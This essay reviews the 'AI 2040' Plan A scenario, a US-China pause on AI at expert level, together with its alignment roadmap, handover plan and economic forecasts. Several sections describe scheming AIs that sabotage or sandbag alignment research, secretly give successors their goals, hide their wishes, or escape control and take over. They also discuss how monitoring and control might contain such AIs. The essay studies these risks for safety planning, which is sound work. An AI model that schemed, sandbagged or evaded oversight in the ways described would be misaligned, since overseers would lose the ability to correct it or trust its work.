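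The damage would extend beyond data centres. If chip factories survived, the cheater could soon replace the chips, and if its robots survived, they could build new factories. Davidson concludes that both sides would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by the later years would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against a decision to destroy so much.

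In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo accepted that leaders might lose their nerve. He imagined a new American president who favours AI, and companies that have made real progress on alignment and think they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck the world economy, so they let America go ahead. He considers this much better than the present situation, because scientists and rival companies would have had several years to study the AIs and criticise the safety case.

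That defence is reasonable if a country proceeds openly with a decent safety case. It doesn't cover a country that cheats in secret or leaves the deal after a quarrel over something else, such as Taiwan. In those cases the extra chips would still speed up the race, and the years of study might not have produced a solution.

Davidson's possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems detect a violation and bomb the data centres without human approval. A cheater could no longer count on the other side hesitating, but the systems would have to be almost incapable of raising a false alarm.

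### False alarms, accidents and coercion

Nuclear powers can detect a missile launch with radar. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that an intelligence explosion has no equivalent signal. A government would rely on a panel of experts who often disagree, and who might have to interpret a training run that looks like ordinary alignment research. Kokotajlo agrees that dangerous work could be ambiguous, but his greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators might approve something they should have stopped, rather than that they might raise a false alarm.

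Even if no one misjudges an AI, a damaged cable or a software fault could stop the encrypted messages and switch off a country's chips by accident. Engineers could reduce this risk by letting the chips run for a few days without a new message, but a longer grace period weakens the deterrent, and Davidson argues that a cheater might need only a few days.

The power to shut down a rival's economy would also be useful in disputes unrelated to superintelligence. The critic imagines China deciding that its own economy depends less on AI chips, and destroying everyone's compute to come out ahead. An American president might also see an advantage, since the chips in cold storage would heavily favour the United States. A leader might also be unstable. Before signing, each government would have to weigh a vague risk from AI against a concrete one from its main rival.

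Mongolia and Canada would gain leverage as well, because they could seize or destroy the data centres on their own land. Kokotajlo thinks this could persuade a country like Mongolia to take part. He also thinks it plausible that the arrangement could fall through because governments can't agree on who should be able to destroy what.

In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Vitalik Buterin says the arrangement, if it works, would let any of two to five actors trigger a worldwide "compute winter". He prefers this to giving a few actors a switch that they can use on their enemies while exempting themselves. A leader who loses as much as everyone else has less reason to abuse the power, though this protection would be weaker if some countries lost much less than others.

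### How the deal might end

In Kokotajlo's examples of a breakdown, a country ignores every threat and plea, stops letting others see what its data centres are doing, or goes to war for an unrelated reason. The AI Futures Project's supplement on deal decline gives roughly even odds that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights* compares this with a roughly 20 percent risk that a covert project will overtake the deal or get close enough to force an end to it. Its author expects a breakdown to turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset being more than twice as likely.

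Recent arms control offers little reassurance. Messmer (2026) recounts in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, abandoned or violated a wide range of treaties over the past 20 years, and let others expire without a replacement. The Atlantic Council (2026) calls New START a "hollow shell" for the three years between Russia's suspension of the treaty and its expiry.

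A slow decline like this would be particularly hard to handle under Plan A. If China admitted fewer auditors one year and disputed their findings the next, an American president might never have a clear justification for destroying nearly all of the world's compute. Meanwhile, both countries would keep adding chips, so carrying out the threat would become more expensive as the agreement became less reliable. Larsen wants more research on how often comparable agreements decline and what could make this one last longer.

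Davidson also worries about who would win the race after a breakdown, since Plan A helps China catch up. Destroying the new data centres would restore America's lead in compute, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. He thinks that China, with its industrial strength, could then become dominant and its leader could become a global dictator. He still believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

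### Limiting compute instead

Davidson leans towards a version of Plan A that does the reverse, in which governments stop companies from building new data centres and chip factories, and AI improves slowly through better algorithms. This closely resembles GPU arms control. If the deal failed, companies would need time to build the extra chips before they could use them, so governments wouldn't need to threaten each other's economies to prevent a sudden explosion. Larsen adds that this version would be easier to enforce.

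Kokotajlo called it "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it, but he prefers more compute for several reasons. A safe method might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, for example because the AI writes out its reasoning in words that people can read. If the world keeps building chips, companies could have enough compute for the safe method after a year or two, but under a compute cap, using it would slow them down tenfold. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than bigger versions of familiar ones, because they are more likely to break existing alignment techniques. A cap would also mean less economic growth.

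Better algorithms are also more likely to reach hidden projects. Davidson suggests tighter security, methods that work only with enormous compute, and software tailored so closely to the legal projects' chips that it runs badly on anything else. Tighter security would probably mean giving up some of Plan A's research transparency.

Davidson isn't sure which version is safer, so he would begin with the one that is easier to change. If new algorithms turned out to be hard to align, governments could allow more data centres. If they instead built data centres first and then found they couldn't reliably destroy them in a crisis, they would have to persuade their own companies to demolish extremely valuable property in peacetime.

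This argument is good for chips, but it leaves out what happens to algorithms in the meantime. A government that capped compute and later changed its mind could add data centres, but every method that researchers had discovered and leaked would remain available to anyone with enough chips to use it.

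## From renewed training in 2030 to superintelligence in 2040

AI companies resume training in January 2030 under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. The companies also have to make safety cases for their new models. A safety case is an argument, backed by tests and other evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already write safety cases for regulators in some countries.

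The Consortium prefers bigger training runs to new algorithms, which should make safety cases easier to write. If next year's model is a larger version of this year's, much of the old evidence probably still applies, whereas researchers might have to build the safety case from scratch for a new kind of AI.

Regulators may struggle to tell when a company has exceeded the ceiling, as a critic illustrated with a short story in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post. In the story, India's leading company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it, and the paper leaves out too much for them to reproduce the work. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it makes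 progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make AIs more inclined to scheme. The regulator takes another month to call the president, who is busy with a war and a speech about the fish.

The critic thinks this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that the companies most willing to get around the rules would gain an advantage. Good AI assistants might help the regulators, but the critic doubts they would fix the dysfunction.

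This seems a fair picture of how government agencies work. It matters more from 2035, when the ceiling has to stay fixed, than in the early 2030s, when the ceiling is rising anyway and an unplanned improvement only uses up some of the next increase. Alignment research produces some algorithmic progress, so the AIs would keep finding ways to make themselves more capable throughout the pause, and regulators would have to stop companies from using those improvements.

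### When regulators approve a bad safety case

Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the AI Futures Project also considered how the story might go if regulators approved flawed safety cases, the mistake Kokotajlo fears most.

With dozens of companies at the frontier, regulators would have many chances to wrongly approve a safety case. Suppose 30 companies each submit two safety cases a year for five years, or 300 in total. If regulators wrongly approve one in a hundred, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95 percent. If they wrongly approve one in a thousand, the chance is still about 26 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and most mistakes wouldn't be disasters, because a model well below expert level probably couldn't do much damage before somebody withdrew it. But regulators would need to become more reliable as the models became more dangerous,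 while the companies' arguments became harder to follow.

### Why stop at expert level

Rodriguez and Cox use the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for the level at which the Consortium pauses. These AIs resemble human experts but are cheaper and faster, and their population doubles once or twice a year. Over a five-year pause, that would multiply their number by 32 to about 1,000. The pause therefore limits how capable each AI is, but the total work AIs do keeps growing, and so does the amount that needs supervision.

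Greenblatt and Larsen explain the choice of stopping point in a supplement, the Alignment Roadmap, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises and reorganises. They wrote the roadmap for Plan C, which assumes a lead of one to twelve months. They call it a very rough draft and say an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan it describes. Much of the reasoning also applies to Plan A, which allows years for the same work.

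The two most important thresholds in the roadmap are the least capable AI that could take over managing AI development if people could trust it, and the most capable AI that people can still control. Greenblatt and Larsen would normally pause at the first. The AIs would be less useful as researchers if developers stopped much earlier. Continuing past that point would make the AIs more dangerous and might not speed up the research, since people would have to hold them back until they understood what the AIs had done.

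This works only if people can still control an AI that is capable enough to take over, and nobody knows whether they can. If control fails before AIs reach that level, developers must either stop with weaker AIs or continue without reliable control. Under Plan C, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some of that risk to leave more time for the work at the end. Plan A's longer schedule should make taking that risk unnecessary.

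Alexander gives a simpler reason in *Introducing Plan A*. Today's imperfect alignment techniques might mostly still work on AIs at the level of top humans, because those AIs are close enough to current ones. More capable AIs would act more independently, scheme more coherently and have options their training hadn't prepared them for. Plan A doesn't depend on the expert-level AIs behaving well, because they work in guarded data centres under constant monitoring. Alexander thinks these measures could contain a human-level AI but not a superintelligence.

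One commenter under the launch post found it hard to take seriously a world with millions of human-level AIs and public algorithms in which people can still choose, after ten years, whether to hand over power, and suspects that the point of no return may already have come with OpenAI's first reasoning models. An author replied that the plan depends on two claims: that developers can make control work for AIs up to about the level of top experts, and that alignment will then take a couple of years. The pause has to come at a lower capability level if control stops working sooner, and it has to last longer if alignment takes more time.

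That reply is reasonable, but less capable AIs would presumably take longer to solve alignment. An earlier pause would therefore also have to be longer, and the agreement might not last that long.

Another commenter would stop general AI progress as soon as possible, allow narrow uses such as drug development, and let the economy absorb the AI of 2026 over the next 50 to 100 years. They think it is crazy to leave so little margin before the point where people lose control. Plan A could partly meet this objection by adding another pause before superintelligence. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a company with a large lead can stop early and still have enough time later, and under Plan A every company is in roughly that position.

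### Getting useful research from AIs that might be lying

Alexander expects AIs to put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment during the pause. Kokotajlo's billion AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than people, would do 100 billion researcher-years of work every calendar year. If a million human scientists checked it, each would have to cover 100,000 researcher-years a year. People can't read more than a tiny sample of that, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AIs are honest and good at the job.

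AIs might not do alignment research well. A scheming AI, meaning one that hides its goals while working towards them, could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that such an AI would help design its successor and secretly give it the same goals. An AI that isn't scheming could still have learned to produce whatever its human graders like, or it could simply be bad at the research. Today's AIs are better at coding than at alignment research, partly because code is easier to check, and they are good at producing philosophy that sounds valid but isn't.

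Alexander proposes that researchers work in stages. They would first use whatever honest work they can get from the AIs to make the AIs more trustworthy, and only then give them the whole problem. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, this means ruling out scheming before relying on ordinary tests, because a scheming AI would behave well in any test it recognised.

Researchers would learn how to prevent scheming by studying models that resemble schemers. The best evidence would come from natural schemers, AIs that had started scheming without anyone teaching them to, but these would try not to get caught. Researchers can also train an AI to act like a schemer, although it may differ from a real one in the ways that matter. A looser analogy is an AI that expresses conservative views only when it is confident the user is conservative. Like a schemer, it changes its behaviour according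 to who seems to be listening. The roadmap includes a low-confidence guess that half the value of this research will come from natural schemers, a third from looser analogies and a sixth from trained imitations.

Once researchers are fairly sure that an AI isn't faking, they can test how well it handles questions whose answers are hard to check, by using questions that are hard for the AI but whose answers people already know or can find out. They could train an AI without certain discoveries in physics or mathematics and see whether it rediscovers them, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and ask for a strategy that they can judge with hindsight. They could have it design a rocket without any testing, then build the rocket and see if it flies. They could also compare its ideas about alignment theory with research groups' unpublished work. They would keep some tests out of training,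 to check whether the AI had learned to reason well or only to pass the tests it was trained on.

These tests rest on the assumption that an AI with good judgement in physics will also have good judgement about alignment. That may be partly true, but nobody can test a superintelligence the way they would a rocket, by seeing whether it works and starting again if it fails. Training AIs on such problems would also make them generally more capable, which Greenblatt and Larsen admit could speed up the takeoff.

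If testing doesn't work, researchers will need methods they can trust for reasons other than test results. The most promising is to keep the AI's reasoning readable, so that it can't plan anything complicated without leaving a trace. Plan A should make this easier by reducing the competitive pressure to adopt unreadable reasoning.

The pause also helps because AIs probably speed up alignment research less than other AI research. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that if AIs multiply the labour going into AI research by some factor, they multiply safety labour by that factor to the power of 0.6. Tripling the labour for general AI research would then multiply safety labour by 1.9, and a 15-fold increase would multiply it by about 5. In a race, safety research would fall further behind as AIs improved. During the expert-level pause, it could catch up as long as the ceiling held.

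### What would justify each step

Developers need different evidence as they give AIs more responsibility. The table combines the roadmap's tests with Alexander's account of the later steps.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | What to do without that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ceiling to expert level | Safeguards hold even against an AI that is trying to defeat them | Pause at a lower level |
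| Let AIs do most of the alignment research | Methods for preventing scheming work on the models that most resemble schemers | Use only methods that researchers have independent reasons to trust |
| Hand over some state powers | AIs accept correction and show good judgement on problems that are hard to check | Extend the pause |
| Build superintelligence | An alignment method that should still work on far more capable AIs | Wait, for decades if necessary |

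Developers might also catch an AI scheming partway through. Greenblatt and Larsen say they should then tell the public, reconsider how they are using the model, and keep records good enough to convince a rival government that nobody staged the incident. Ideally, the AI wouldn't find out that they had caught it. It is less clear whether they should train the AI to stop, since this might only teach it to hide its scheming better.

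Such an incident could be very useful under Plan A, because scientists everywhere could study it. But Greenblatt and Larsen think it very plausible that, without an agreement, companies would repeatedly catch their AIs misbehaving and governments would still fail to coordinate a slowdown.

### Confident and wrong

Soares predicts that people and AIs would converge on wrong answers. This would be a problem for the whole approach, because agreement among a billion AIs is weak evidence if they all learned from similar data and the same graders. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge the danger. Developers can change course if they know a research method has failed, but if it fails while seeming to work, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that "we're just in trouble", although control could still provide a separate defence.

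Plan A improves the chances of noticing such a failure. Outsiders could check the research, and companies in several countries could train AIs in different ways and compare their conclusions. But the companies would all have a financial reason to prefer the answer that let them continue.

Another commenter pointed out that the scenario seems to assume AIs will become philosophically competent without special effort. People will have to decide what they want from superintelligence, and AIs that reason badly about values could give them bad advice without intending to deceive them. An author agreed in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion that this competence may be very difficult to achieve, and wished the group had thought and written about it more carefully. The scenario mostly relies on many people making progress over years of work with roughly human-level AIs.

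If alignment proves too hard, a possible alternative in the roadmap is to copy human brains into software. These digital people could work as fast as AIs, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that people can't check. The roadmap estimates, though with great uncertainty, that this would take three to five years with powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars. The project would be almost hopeless under Plan C but could just fit into Plan A's second pause.

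Some commenters would rather make people more intelligent through genetics. One co-author doubts this would help as much as they expect, because many of the people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, and a more intelligent population might just race faster.

Kokotajlo would let the pause continue for as long as alignment remained unsolved, but he doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he thinks alignment is probably solvable, though not in three months and probably not in time.

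### Making deals with AIs

Plan A also includes some cooperation with AIs. Alexander writes that if any AIs escaped, or made progress towards escaping, people would prepare to trade with them rather than treat them purely as enemies. The scenario also briefly describes rewarding misaligned AIs that cooperate. An AI that wanted something harmless might admit this and do honest work in return for some of what it wanted, if it believed people would keep their promise.

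A commenter asked why misaligned AIs should get rewards when aligned ones get nothing. Another replied that an aligned AI already wants what people want, but agreed that the policy could create strange incentives. Ideally, an AI that shares 10 percent of human values would prefer to become one that shares 98 percent, because people would then be less likely to shut it down and would still respect the 2 percent that differed. If people bargained only with hostile AIs, the AI would have a reason not to change.

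An author agreed that aligned AIs should be rewarded too, especially since many AIs will fall somewhere between aligned and misaligned. The commenter still worried that developers would treat any AI that wanted something for itself as dangerous. AIs would then learn to hide such wishes from researchers, and nobody could offer them a deal. The commenter also noted that in both of the scenario's examples the reward goes to someone other than the AI that made the choice, which seems a weaker incentive.

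These objections are about how to make deals, and AI 2040 accepts that they need more research. Deals can't replace control, because an AI that expects to win everything has little reason to settle for a share. Deals would probably work best during the expert-level pause, when the AIs are capable enough to understand an offer but still have a poor chance of taking over.

### The handover

Around 2040 in the scenario, people become very confident that their AIs are aligned. *Introducing Plan A* describes them then handing the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keeping the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday decisions about things like taxes, schools and trade. But an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles, and it refuses to launch them if someone attempts a coup and tries to fire them for no reason.

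Alexander would give up these powers because he thinks most of the dangers of waiting, such as cheating or nuclear war, come from people. That is why he would drop the deadline for superintelligence afterwards.

The roadmap uses "handoff" more broadly, to mean that AIs do nearly all the work of developing their successors, handle outside threats and make the strategic decisions. A government could give AIs a veto over nuclear launches without giving them any of this, or let them run AI research while generals kept control of the missiles. The broader handoff probably matters more in the long run, because whoever designs the next generation of AIs strongly influences what those AIs value.

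Before either handover, countries have to decide whether the AIs should follow the government, the general will of humanity, or the AIs' own best understanding of morality. Greenblatt and Larsen aren't sure, but their best guess is that AIs should be corrigible, meaning that they follow instructions from the proper source, such as a political institution, and never resist people's attempts to correct or oversee them. Alexander thinks each country would probably give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose. The AIs would then settle any conflicts through bargaining that people couldn't understand.

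A corrigible AI is hard to use as a guard against coups, because it has to accept correction from the legitimate government but refuse it from people who have seized the government. Telling the two apart is easy when soldiers storm a parliament, but much harder when an elected president postpones an election during an emergency and the courts are divided. If the president then orders engineers to retrain the AI, it has to decide whether to let them. Countries would need to write very careful rules for such cases before the handover, because afterwards they might be unable to change the rules without the AI's consent.

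Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique and improve the plan before publication, would prefer a slower handover than the scenario's. Mowshowitz agrees, and says the authors would prefer this too. Alexander says superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for the sake of the story.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to make their AIs too capable too quickly, and to keep believing that people are in charge after the work has become too fast for people to follow. They think this gradual drift would probably be riskier than a planned handover at a clear point. Governments could make the handover both slow and deliberate by transferring one power at a time, with a test and a public decision before each transfer and several years afterward in which people could take the power back.

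### Superintelligence and space

Even after the handover, superintelligence requires stronger evidence of alignment, because a method that works on human-level AIs could fail on much more capable ones. In Alexander's best case, researchers replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind that they can prove to be aligned, or at least corrigible. Such a proof would need an exact definition of alignment, which researchers don't yet have.

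The scenario's superintelligences solve the philosophical problems that have solutions and help human governments plan for a future in space. The AI Futures Project moved most of this into an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, everyone on Earth gets tickets to a share of space, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the universe that humanity can reach. People can sell their tickets, and rules forbid slavery and torture wherever anyone settles. A critic in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion doubted that many people would sell, or that there would be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the tickets. The critic also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another commenter replied that agreeing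 to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives to religious war, and that dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a few thousand years.

That might not be true of settlers with advanced AI. A third participant imagined believers telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and others doing the same to prove their loyalty. Plan A's rules might therefore need to limit permanent commitments as well as slavery and torture. The participant suggested working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and using that as a guide.

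Someone asked why the delegates negotiating the space treaty don't have their AIs solve moral philosophy first. An author replied that this was basically the right approach, and that the group had described tickets and rules to show concretely what a solution might look like.

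## Growth, work and income in the scenario's 2030s

In *AI 2040*, the economy is transformed well before superintelligence arrives. By 2033, 60 million AI agents work around the clock at 20 times human speed, according to passages from the scenario quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* Every week they do as much thinking as about 5 billion people working 40 hours each, which is more people than the world's workforce. Their output would be smaller than this comparison suggests, because they would still have to wait for things like deliveries and signatures.

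### How an economy could double in a year

In an ordinary economy, doubling the number of factories and machines raises output by only about 25 to 30 percent, according to a standard textbook formula, because there are no extra workers to run them. If AIs can replace office workers and robots can replace manual workers, companies can build more of both. Doubling machines, AIs and robots together roughly doubles output, and companies can invest the extra output in the next doubling.

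The speed of growth then depends on how quickly machines produce output worth what they cost. Today's rich economies use roughly $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year. If they invested that whole dollar in new capital, with nothing spent on consumption or repairs, their capital would grow by a third in a year. To double every year, they would need machines that each produced at least their own cost in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series, argues that such rapid growth is physically possible once labour is automated, and that neither scarce resources nor construction delays would prevent it.

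Better technology can add to this. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, links the two processes. More compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more work, and investors spend some of the proceeds on more compute. The model also includes a cost for changing the economy quickly.

The AI Futures Project describes its own model in a supplement on the economics of Plan A. The main result, according to a footnote that a reader copied under the project's launch post, is that world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. It would grow even more if governments hadn't negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. (The footnote originally read "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 10^200.) Output can grow this much during the slowdown because the expert-level pause limits how capable each AI is, while companies can keep adding AIs and robots.

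### What the growth figures add up to

The published growth figures look inconsistent at first. One is about 50 percent for 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox give about 85 percent for 2032–33 and say that countries cap growth at one doubling a year. 80,000 Hours says output could double every year, but ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024, not 200.

The figures are consistent if growth speeds up over several years and then stays at the cap. The table's growth for 2030 and 2031 is what remains after accounting for the other numbers.

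| Years | Growth per year | Output at the end, compared with 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030–31 | 6% | 1.1 times |
| 2032 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 2033 | 85% | 3.1 times |
| 2034–39 | 100% | 200 times |

If the 85 percent is read as growth in 2033, the economy has to double in each of the decade's last six years to grow 200-fold. If it grew by only 50 percent in one of those years, the decade's total would fall to 150-fold. A war, a recession or a dispute over permits could easily cause that, so the 200-fold figure depends on very little going wrong.

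### Permits and zones

Governments enforce the growth cap through a cap-and-trade system like the one the European Union already uses for carbon emissions. They decide how much compute and how many robots companies may add, and issue permits for that amount. Companies pay for the permits and can trade them, so the permits tend to go to whoever can make the most money from them.

Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year to own and run, and does work worth $50,000. If permits are scarce, companies will bid up to $40,000 a year for one at auction. Without a cap, they would keep building robots until competition pushed the price of the work down towards $10,000, and customers would keep the difference. The permit system collects much of that money for the public, but goods cost more than they would without the cap.

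It also makes owning AI much less profitable. That may be one reason Larsen and Dean, on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, discussed whether AI stocks might do worse than a broad index.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, asked what would stop the people in charge of the limits from creating artificial scarcity to enrich themselves. Even if officials were honest, the dividend would give people a stake in a limit that is meant for safety. If issuing fewer permits raised the price enough to increase revenue, the government would have a financial reason to be stricter than safety required. If issuing more permits increased revenue, voters would press for a looser cap.

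The cap is also meant to prevent an economic arms race. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, America's economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and America could easily crush China. A common cap helps, but countries could still grow at different rates under it. If America's economy doubled every year and China's grew by 80 percent, the ratio between them would still almost triple in a decade. Governments would therefore have to negotiate how many permits each country gets, which would probably be as hard as agreeing on a ceiling for AI capabilities.

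The monitored economic zones address a different danger, that someone could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. Foreign inspectors can watch a limited number of industrial sites much more easily than a whole country. Alexander adds that the zones would keep a 200-storey nano-assembly plant away from people's homes.

### The citizen's dividend

The American government pays most of the permit fees to its adult citizens as a dividend. Alexander says the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, while Benzinga's quotations have it starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Larsen and Dean used the $1 million and $10 million figures on the podcast, so Benzinga's figures are probably more reliable. Alexander may have been working from a different draft.

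His figures are also hard to reconcile with the growth path. The dividend is pegged to compute, and the dollar amounts are adjusted for the extreme fall in most prices. It rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, while the cap allows the economy to grow only fourfold. The dividend can grow faster than the economy for a while, but only by taking a larger share of it.

If the United States had 275 million adults, produced $34 trillion in 2029 and then grew at the rates in the table, it would produce about $425 trillion in 2035. Alexander's dividend would cost $440 trillion, more than the country's entire output. The $1 million version would cost $275 trillion, or about 65 percent of output, compared with 22 percent for the first payments in 2032. America might grow faster than the world average, which would make all these shares smaller. But even the $1 million version would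 require the government to collect and pay out a far larger share of national income than it ever has.

A dividend worth 65 percent of output could also leave too little for investment, because an economy that doubles every year has to put much of its output into new machines. If households spent the whole dividend, at most 35 percent of output would be left to invest, and each dollar of machines would have to produce nearly $3 a year, about nine times as much as today. Households would probably save some of the money, and growth would depend heavily on how much. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports a smaller-scale example, a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which automation leads to either growth rate depending on how saving responds. Households that live hand to mouth lose substantially in the model.

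America also pays about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year each, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it has its own AI boom. The first payments would cost $4.8 trillion a year and more than double many incomes in the poorest countries. But an American would receive about 38 times as much as a recipient abroad at first, and 100 times as much in 2035. According to the footnote, the average human's real wealth also rises about 200-fold. An average can rise that much while most people gain far less, and how much they gain would depend on whether their own countries got data centres, robots and permits.

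Some things would not get cheaper. Robots can build more apartments, but they can't make more land in central Paris, and if everyone receives a million dollars a year, people will bid up the price of whatever remains scarce.

Whether the payments would last is a political question. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Such transfers could continue indefinitely, though the essay acknowledges that people might understandably want a stronger guarantee. Today's pensioners have working relatives who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, but in 2037 almost everyone would be a recipient, and the money would come from machines that governments and companies control. Under Plan A, having dozens of competing companies and open research is meant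 to make it harder for any small group to cut everyone else off.

### Eight percent in work

In the scenario, AIs do 85 percent of labour by 2035, according to Benzinga, and Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. About 60 percent of American adults work today. If the 8 percent also refers to adults, roughly seven in eight workers would lose or leave their jobs, most of them within about four years. By comparison, American unemployment rose by about 22 percentage points during the worst four years of the Great Depression.

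Kokotajlo expects people to have more than they need materially, with new apartment buildings built by robots and almost everything cheap. He is less sure how politics and society will change. In his interview with Rodriguez, he predicted that the political factions of 2037 would have little in common with today's and that many ideologies would have faded, as happened during the Industrial Revolution. Society would change more slowly than the AIs' speed suggests, because people would think no faster than they do now. But the change would feel very rapid to them, because they would be talking to assistants that think a hundred times faster.

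### A slowdown that promises a boom

Alexander uses all this to argue that people who want faster technological progress should support Plan A, because even with the slowdown, he imagines progress much faster than they hope for. He writes that if the economist Tyler Cowen wants double-digit growth in the 2030s, Plan A will give him triple-digit growth, and if the investor Marc Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, he can have it by 2035.

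The comparison mixes two sets of beliefs. Plan A's growth comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of what AI can do, while the dates he gives Cowen and Andreessen come from more modest expectations. Someone who accepts the group's forecast should compare Plan A with a race, which would bring superintelligence years earlier. Without that forecast, there is no reason to expect 200-fold growth under Plan A either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point with the example of one side wanting to speed up to get an invention by 2040 and the other wanting to slow down and get it in 2036. The two sides are talking past each other, though the commenter thought they might still reach an agreement.

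Alexander's argument is effective against the charge that Plan A means stagnation. On the group's own assumptions, the world under Plan A would be much richer than today's, and people would give up some speed for a better chance of surviving to enjoy it. He also concedes that if AI will bring only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

The same picture can seem bleak to people who like their jobs or distrust the government. Other commenters on the blog described a population living on the dole with no skills to bargain with. One replied that whether people were poor would depend on how productive the AI economy was and on the politics of the dole. Another doubted that governments would choose to spend the money this way or dare to tax the companies heavily. The short-seller Jim Chanos wrote on X that the dividend would come about when SpaceX was worth more than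 global output, and added "Seems reasonable."

The promise of wealth could therefore appeal to investors but frighten voters. A campaign for Plan A would have to explain the dividend before people started losing their jobs, and persuade them that a later government couldn't easily cancel it.

### Why many economists expect much less

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5 percent, an economy would grow by about 55 percent in a decade. Moll and Imas, who is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, both believe that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect the economy with what Milton Friedman, writing about monetary policy, called "long and variable lags".

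Companies take time to adopt new technology, and laws and institutions can slow them down further. Suppose a block of flats takes a year to get planning permission and six months to build. Robots that built it overnight would cut the total from 18 months to 12, but even better robots couldn't cut it further unless the planning rules changed. The scenario deals with such delays partly by assuming that trusted AI forecasters help voters and politicians make better decisions. That assumption may be optimistic about the politics of the early 2030s.

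Falling prices also limit how much a single breakthrough can add to growth. If people spend 10 percent of their income on software and it becomes almost free, they can buy about 11 percent more of everything else. The economy can't grow 200-fold unless automation reaches nearly everything people spend money on, including care, housing and energy.

Automated research may also run into diminishing returns. If each doubling of technology requires four times as much research as the one before, then a hundred times as much research brings a little over three doublings, or about a tenfold improvement. This objection weakens Plan A's forecast less than the others do, because an economy that can manufacture its own workers could grow very fast even if its technology stopped improving.

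The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is a central idea in the literature that Trammell and Korinek review in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). Growth can take off if robots can replace people everywhere, but if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks hold back the rest of the economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that people who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That seems mostly right over the long run, but Moll and Imas's argument is about the next 10 to 15 years, and a technology could be capable of full automation well before companies and governments put it to use.

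These forecasts are very sensitive to their assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that used the same formula with different inputs and reached very different conclusions. The formula multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the percentage it cuts from the cost of that work. If AI affects 5 percent of work and cuts its cost by 15 percent, productivity rises by less than 1 percent in total, but if it affects half of all work and cuts the cost by 50 percent, productivity rises by 25 percent.

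AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent. Plan A's figures for 2032 and later are above that range. RAND simulated the economy from 2025 to 2045. In its scenario for the possible arrival of human-level AI, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster if it embraces AI agents.

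Models that produce explosive growth have their own problems. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that experiments with the GATE model led its researchers to think such growth was possible in a wider range of cases than they had expected. They were also wary of adding bottlenecks just to make the results look reasonable. But in the same model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output and fifty times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Investors may have been missing an enormous opportunity, or the model may leave out something they understand.

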